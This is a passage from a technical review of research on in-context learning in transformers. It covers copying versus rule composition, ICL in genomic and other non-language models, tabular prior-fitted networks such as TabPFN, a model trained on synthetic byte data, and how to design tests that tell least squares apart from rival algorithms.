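| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

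The two models' overall scores on the standard test are nearly equal only because the ordinary model did well on the three sentence-level tasks, apparently by copying answers from the examples. On the other 31 tasks, the ordinary model averages 18.8% and HAPAX 20.4%.

HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing practice at it. Every token that still counts toward the loss completes a *new* pair, so copying whatever followed the previous token last time is always wrong there. Şahin and colleagues found that six of the ten heads that best located the earlier occurrence made the right token less likely. The penalty may explain part of HAPAX's lead when the answer never appears in the examples, where it helps not to repeat them.

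The experiment is still strong evidence that this kind of ICL can develop without much practice at exact copying. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, showed similar trends. But most of the 34 tasks draw on facts or word forms that a model could learn from ordinary text, so they mainly test whether it recognizes the task. The training text also still contained all the parallel structures that weren't exact repetitions.

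### From copying to combining rules

Recognizing a familiar task isn't enough when a prompt defines its own rules. *From Copying to Composition* (October 2026) uses invented word endings. One prompt defines "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives three examples, "gib-il-um" for one small gib, "vok-il-nak" for many small voks and "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to produce the word for many big wugs. Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the most similar example writes "wug-or-um".

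The endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorized them. The researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers:

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}}+p_{\text{correct}}}$$

Of 17 language models, six had a value of at least 0.70 and so mostly copied, eight had at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the rules.

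The researchers also followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training. At each checkpoint, they stopped the model from attending to one part of the prompt and measured how much its preference changed. Early in training, the misleading ending in the nearest example had the largest effect, but later the word "many" in the question did.

| What changed in OLMo-2-7B | Tokens of training |
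|---|---|
| The question began to matter more than the nearest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| The model chose the right answer out of four more often than chance | About 1.5 trillion |
| It wrote the right answer without being given choices | About 3.6 trillion |

Two other series of checkpoints, OLMo-3 and Comma, met every criterion for the same order of changes. The evidence elsewhere is weaker because 11 of the 16 other series never passed the accuracy threshold. Şahin's models trained on about 42 billion tokens, far fewer than OLMo-2-7B had seen when any of these changes occurred. ICL that relies on familiar facts may therefore appear very early in training, while the ability to combine new rules from a prompt may appear much later.

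SmolLM2-1.7B learned this task from a small share of synthetic documents but not from natural passages with definitions. Further experiments help explain why. In one, a smaller model's attention heads that favored copying were penalized until they gave the misleading ending very little attention. The model still never wrote the right answer, so removing the copying strategy was not enough to produce a better one. Synthetic documents worked equally well when every combination in their questions already appeared elsewhere in the document, so the models benefited from practice in answering questions from temporary definitions.

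A language model wrote another group of exercises from real documents, each defining a label or term and then asking a question about it. After fine-tuning on 57 million tokens of these, SmolLM2-1.7B improved at classifying text with made-up labels by about 17 percentage points on two datasets and 4 points on a third, but it did not improve at the word endings. The synthetic documents for word endings had the same definition-and-question form as the test. So even in real language models, training in a format close to the test mostly improved performance in that format.

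### Genomes, proteins and chess

If ICL depends on some special feature of human language, models trained on other data shouldn't learn in context. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. Evo2 received the problems with two random DNA letters standing for 0 and 1, and the language model Qwen3 received the same problems with two random digits for comparison.

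Accuracy in both model families rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion weights were right more than 40% of the time and Qwen3-14B about 35%. Both families did better than a baseline that always gives the most common output in the prompt.

That baseline is rather easy to beat. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so 128 examples cover half of them. If a rule depends on only four bits, 15 other strings share the query's correct output, and on average seven or eight of them are in the prompt. A model could often succeed by finding a similar string and copying its output. The rule that flips every bit is a more convincing test, because each string has its own output, so the right answer never appears among the example outputs. The largest Evo2 model got it right in five of eight attempts, and Qwen3-14B in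 none.

This doesn't make Evo2 a better learner than Qwen3. Breslow and colleagues report that Qwen3 easily learned to repeat a string when the examples had the usual arrows and line breaks, but succeeded in only one attempt in eight in their unusual format. DNA models also train only on long sequences of a few letters, which these prompts resemble. The researchers present the result as proof that ICL can arise without human language, and it supports that claim.

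In September 2026, Breslow and colleagues extended the test to eight kinds of data in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, using the same 100 rules. They added a better control, which shuffles the outputs among the examples. A model that only picks up which outputs are common should do equally well with shuffled examples, so a model that does better with the correct pairs must be using the link between input and output. For rules with only two outputs, complete shuffling teaches the opposite rule and exaggerates the advantage of correct pairs, but a model that ignores the link would still show no advantage.

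Models of language, genomes, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences all benefited from the correct pairs. All of these except the image models tended to benefit most on the same rules. A chess model showed no such benefit, and a music model showed only a weak one after many examples. So structured sequences and next-token training aren't enough by themselves to produce in-context learning.

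Two of the successes are less clear cases of emergent ICL. The time-series model had trained partly on synthetic series, and the integer model on a public encyclopedia of number sequences. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that the encyclopedia contains tasks resembling the test. They accept both cases as emergent because, as far as they know, nobody designed the data to produce ICL. That is a reasonable definition of "emergent", but it means that emergent ICL can come from data that resembles the test.

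### How much practice does ordinary text contain?

Shen and colleagues distinguished models trained on the ICL objective from models trained on text. If text is full of implicit tasks, the two differ in degree. Two findings support this view. Damaging parallel structures in the training text weakens ICL far more than random damage does, and Chan found that the balance between context and memory shifts gradually with the data.

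Nobody can yet determine the degree from these experiments, however. The parallel-structures study scored pairs of phrases and counted the strongest as parallel structures, using chosen cutoffs from 5% to 20%, so those percentages don't measure how common implicit tasks are. Its method also counts very loose patterns, such as a pronoun followed by a verb, which hardly amount to tasks with an input and an output. The 31.7% of tokens that HAPAX ignored was measured, not chosen, but it covers only repeated pairs, and ICL on most of the 34 tasks survived without them.

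The experiments also don't show whether a model trained from the start on text without parallel structures would learn in context. HAPAX comes closest because it trained new models, but it removed the reward for only one kind of pattern.

A single scale may also be too simple. The synthetic documents that taught SmolLM2 to combine word endings and the natural passages that failed to do so both contained definitions, but they differed in what a model had to do to predict the text. Under the ICL objective, every scored answer after the first few examples depends on the rule in the prompt, so the objective is extreme in what it requires as well as in quantity. A model can often predict ordinary text from knowledge of the subject, the grammar or the usual next phrase instead.

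## What can studies with matched tasks still show?

A study that trains and tests on the same task distribution is good evidence for some claims about in-context learning (ICL) and poor evidence for others. Much of the dispute comes from using one result to support all of them. "Transformers do least squares in context" could mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Design that supports it | Design that doesn't |
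|---|---|---|
| A transformer can represent the algorithm | Hand-built weights, or a proof that suitable weights exist | Low error alone, since another rule could produce it |
| Training can find it | Training from random weights, with checks that tell the algorithm from its rivals | Hand-built weights |
| The trained model uses it beyond its training tasks | Tests on shifted distributions and new families | Matched tests |
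| Language models use it | Tests for the algorithm's specific errors or internal steps in a model trained on text | Any study that examines only models trained on the generated tasks |

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both of the weaker claims in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*. Their prompts contain 30 input-output pairs that follow one weight vector up to some point and a different one afterward. The ideal method averages the predictions from every possible change point, weighting each by how well that change point explains the data. They proved that, for bounded data, some transformer can approximate this method to any desired accuracy. They then trained GPT-2-style models on prompts that changed after 10 to 20 pairs, and tested them on a change after pair 12. The models that were given only the range of possible change points closely tracked the ideal method.

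By testing at 12, they ruled out a model that always guesses the middle of the range. But 12 is still inside the range, and they acknowledge that a model can learn the range from its training data. To find out whether the model detects changes in general, they would have to put the change after pair 5 or 25, or put two changes in one prompt. They also report that giving a pretrained forecasting model the timing of known changes improved its predictions of disease and market volatility. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model averages over possible change points.

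### When the designer chooses the tasks

Some models are trained on synthetic data so that they can be used on real problems. A prior-fitted network is a transformer trained with the ICL objective on generated datasets. Its designers try to generate tasks that cover the real problems users will bring. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, TabPFN, which is built for tables. A user supplies rows with known labels, such as patients with a diagnosis, and the network predicts the labels of further rows without changing its weights.

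The designers generate each training table by drawing a random graph of causes and effects. Each node's value is a random function of its parents' values, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, plus noise. Some nodes become the columns of the table and another becomes the label. The designers then add complications found in real tables, such as missing values. Each model trains on about 100 million of these tables, so it approximates the Bayes predictor for the distribution the designers chose.

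TabPFN averaged 0.939 on 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, on a scale where the worst method on each dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1. CatBoost, the strongest competing method at default settings, averaged 0.752. With tuning, the scores rose to 0.952 and 0.822. The real datasets did not come from the generator that produced TabPFN's training tasks, so this is a much harder test of generalization than one with matched tasks.

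Part of TabPFN's success comes from the code around the network. That code standardizes every column before passing it to the network, so multiplying a column by three doesn't affect the predictions. Garg's transformer had no such step and failed on tripled inputs. Whether the network or the preprocessing handles the change in scale makes no difference for a product, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the network learned.

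*The Illusion of Replacement* attributes TabPFN's assumptions about data mainly to its synthetic tasks, not to its architecture. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the tasks by changing only the generated tasks and keeping the architecture, optimizer and amount of computation fixed. Their new tasks included misleading columns, which closely track the label in the labeled rows but have a weaker or reversed relation to it in the rows to be predicted. Training on the new mixture of tasks improved accuracy and robustness on real tables, especially irregular ones.

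TabPFN's history fits this. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), version 2.5 generally handled sine waves well but struggled with fast ones, much as Yadlowsky's transformer failed on frequencies extremely rare in its training. Prior Labs improved the wave functions in its generator, and version 3 did well at all frequencies. The company also added tasks that require extrapolation. On a benchmark of 51 datasets, version 3 won more than 80% of its comparisons with tuned ensembles of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost.

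Choosing the tasks is still partly guesswork. *Mitra* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) calls the principles for designing them "poorly understood". *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables, and notes that further training on real tables improved an earlier TabPFN. Tabular foundation models also don't always outperform older methods (*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*).

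*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) found that nine such models generally lost accuracy when the labeled rows and the rows to be predicted came from different populations. In one test, the models had to predict turnout in the South from labeled examples of voters in the rest of the United States. The losses reached 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the shift is within the prompt, and conventional methods also lose accuracy under it, so the result doesn't show that the generated training tasks were too narrow.

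### A model trained on no language

In *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026), Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich applied the same method to a much broader problem. They trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of generated data, which contained no human language, and tested it on Wikipedia.

Each training sequence came from a new random system of 8 to 32 numbers between −1 and 1. At each step, a number changed according to a random function of a few of the others, usually with a little noise. Some numbers changed only every few steps, which created long-range dependencies. The signs of the first eight numbers gave the eight bits of the next byte. Because every sequence had its own system, the model could predict the next byte only by inferring the system from the bytes so far.

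Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes takes 8 bits per byte. On Wikipedia in six languages, the model needed steadily fewer bits per byte as it read, reaching between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes, with its weights fixed throughout. (These figures aren't comparable across languages, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character.) The model also compressed six other kinds of data better than gzip and the stronger compressor PPMd. On source code it needed 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for PPMd. On DNA it needed 1.94, barely better than the 2 bits needed to guess uniformly among four letters.

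It could also learn some tasks from labeled examples. After 8,192 examples, it correctly compared two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. An exact algorithm for comparing numbers would not become less accurate as the numbers got closer.

One of the more striking results concerns prime numbers. The model read a sequence that marks each whole number as prime or not, and by one million its cost was 0.28 bits per number. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare this with 0.37 for a predictor that knows only how common primes are at that size. Two slightly better predictors are easy to calculate:

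| Predictor | Bits per number near one million |
|---|---|
| Knows only how common primes are | 0.37 |
| Also rules out even numbers | 0.30 |
| The trained model | 0.28 |
| Rules out multiples of 2 and of 3 | 0.25 |

The model did only slightly better than a predictor that uses the fact that large primes are odd. That is still more than anyone taught it, but the model was far from finding the rule.

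The results on text have limits too. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that their model predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models do. They don't report a compressor's score for Wikipedia, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from simple statistics such as repeated words and phrases. They also chose the generator's settings by how well training transferred to natural language, so real text influenced the design even though the model never trained on any.

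Even so, these results are strong evidence that synthetic training can yield more than narrow ability. The generator could in principle produce any text, but it would practically never produce English, and the model still learned to predict English from context. The models in the regression studies had narrow ability because they were trained on narrow tasks. This generator combines six kinds of function at random, so its model was trained on far more varied rules.

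The experiment provides much less evidence about ordinary language models. Each training sequence follows one hidden system, so training directly rewarded the model for learning in context, as the ICL objective would. The model's success shows that this training can produce a broad ability, but not that training on text produces the same ability or that the two kinds of model use the same method.

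### Predicting which architecture works better

Synthetic tasks can also help researchers choose between designs for language models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, checked predictions from these tasks in 64 training runs on ordinary text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion weights, and each was trained on one or two trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu had released the code and results by December 2025, before writing the paper.

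The predictions came from models with fewer than 100 million weights, trained on synthetic exercises. Several are about Canon layers, which mix each token's internal vector with those of the three tokens before it. Others are about recurrent models, which compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access each of them.

| Prediction from small synthetic runs | Result in large runs on text |
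|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Confirmed in every setting. At 8 billion weights, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, rose from 60.6 to 62.4 |
| With Canon layers, a simple recurrent model matches a more elaborate one | Confirmed. Their average benchmark scores were within 0.3 points |
| Recurrent models are worse at retrieving facts from the prompt | Confirmed. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best one with 8 billion weights scored 68%, and transformers of that size over 97% |
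| Recurrent models learn to combine several retrieved facts more slowly | Untested in effect, because almost every model was close to guessing |

Earlier medium-sized runs on real text, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, had shown almost none of the benefit of Canon layers, so the tiny synthetic runs were a better guide to the large runs. However, the transformers with Canon layers also used a different position encoding, so the gain can't be attributed to Canon layers alone.

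Predicting which architecture will work better on text doesn't require identifying a mechanism. Only the ranking of the architectures has to carry over from synthetic data to text, and it might do so even if the models solve the synthetic exercises one way and process text in another.

The failed test in the last row shows why the difference matters. Its prompts give three people's birth years, state that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and ask for the birth year of someone in the second group. In the synthetic runs, a small transformer with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect at a similar exercise. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of text, answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, most of their advantage over guessing disappeared.

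Allen-Zhu sums up the difference between what a network can represent and what it learns in training as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". In the birth-year test, learning also depended on the kind of data, as transformers learned the skill easily from one kind and barely learned it from another. These were base models, without the later training that commercial models receive.

### Tests that could support stronger claims

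Experimenters who want to claim more than a good fit to the training tasks need tests that their favored explanation could fail. The studies covered so far suggest five steps:

1. Hold out whole families of functions, as Yadlowsky and Wang did, as well as individual functions.
2. Report results separately for new inputs, new tasks, new task distributions and new families, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
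3. Compare the model with several methods that agree on the training distribution and disagree elsewhere.
4. Vary both the number of training tasks and their spread, since Goddard and colleagues found that generalization depends on both.
5. Work out which specific errors the proposed algorithm would make, and look for them in a model trained on ordinary text.

It also helps to check whether the test prompts look unfamiliar inside the model, which Hill's spectral signature can indicate.

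Imagine a paper called "Transformers perform least squares in context". Each training prompt has 20 examples of $y=wx$ plus noise of variance 1. The weight $w$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, every input is 1 or −1, and the query is always 1, so the ideal answer is $w$. On new prompts, the transformer's average squared error is 0.05, the same as for ordinary least squares (OLS). The paper concludes that the transformer runs OLS and that language models probably do too.

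At least four rules would produce about the same error on those prompts. They come apart when the weight is 10, or when the example inputs are 3 and −3:

| Rule | Matched prompts | Weight of 10 | Inputs of 3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS, $\sum xy/\sum x^2$ | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Bayes predictor for the training tasks, $\sum xy/(\sum x^2+1)$ | 0.048 | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| One gradient step of fixed size, $\sum xy/20$ | 0.050 | 0.05 | 64 |
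| OLS with predictions cut off at ±4 | 0.050 | 36 | 0.006 |

Neither altered test is enough alone. Testing with a larger weight can't distinguish OLS from a single gradient step, and testing with larger inputs can't distinguish OLS from OLS with a cutoff or from the Bayes predictor.

In a new family, the output could equal $w$ whatever the sign of the input. All four rules would then do slightly worse than always answering zero. If the transformer succeeded, it would have to be using something other than these rules, while a failure would be compatible with any of the four.

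The transformer should also be retrained on short and long lists of weights, and on weights from narrower and wider ranges. But varying the weights would not be enough. With inputs of 1 and −1, $\sum x^2$ is 20 in every training prompt, so dividing by $\sum x^2$ and dividing by 20 give the same training loss. For the losses to differ, the training inputs would also have to vary in magnitude.

Suppose the transformer's errors are 0.05 for the larger weight and 64 for the larger inputs. These results would support the claim that training found a rule that behaves like one gradient step and works for weights far larger than those in training, but they would contradict the claim about OLS.

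They would still have no evidence about language models. To get some, they could write the examples as text and check whether tripling the inputs makes a pretrained model's slopes nine times too large. They could also reorder the examples, as Shen and colleagues did with LLaMA, because none of the four rules depends on order. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) uses a design similar to the first test. It gives TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open language model, linear problems with inputs from ranges of different widths, and compares its errors with those of one gradient step.

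With a language model, researchers can test kinds of generalization that they can't test with a model of number sequences. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish between learning something new, learning it from a new kind of presentation, and applying it in a new way. The imagined paper tests only the first. To test the second, researchers could state the rule in a sentence or show it as a graph instead of giving examples. To test the third, they could teach a model a function using whole numbers, then ask the model to apply the function to fractions or write it as code.

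Lampinen and colleagues found that a language model can apply a learned function flexibly in simple cases, but they warn that training in which context is useful doesn't guarantee any particular kind of generalization. Success at one kind doesn't imply success at another. For example, Claude 3 Opus did well on regression problems but in one case wrote a formula that didn't match its own answer.
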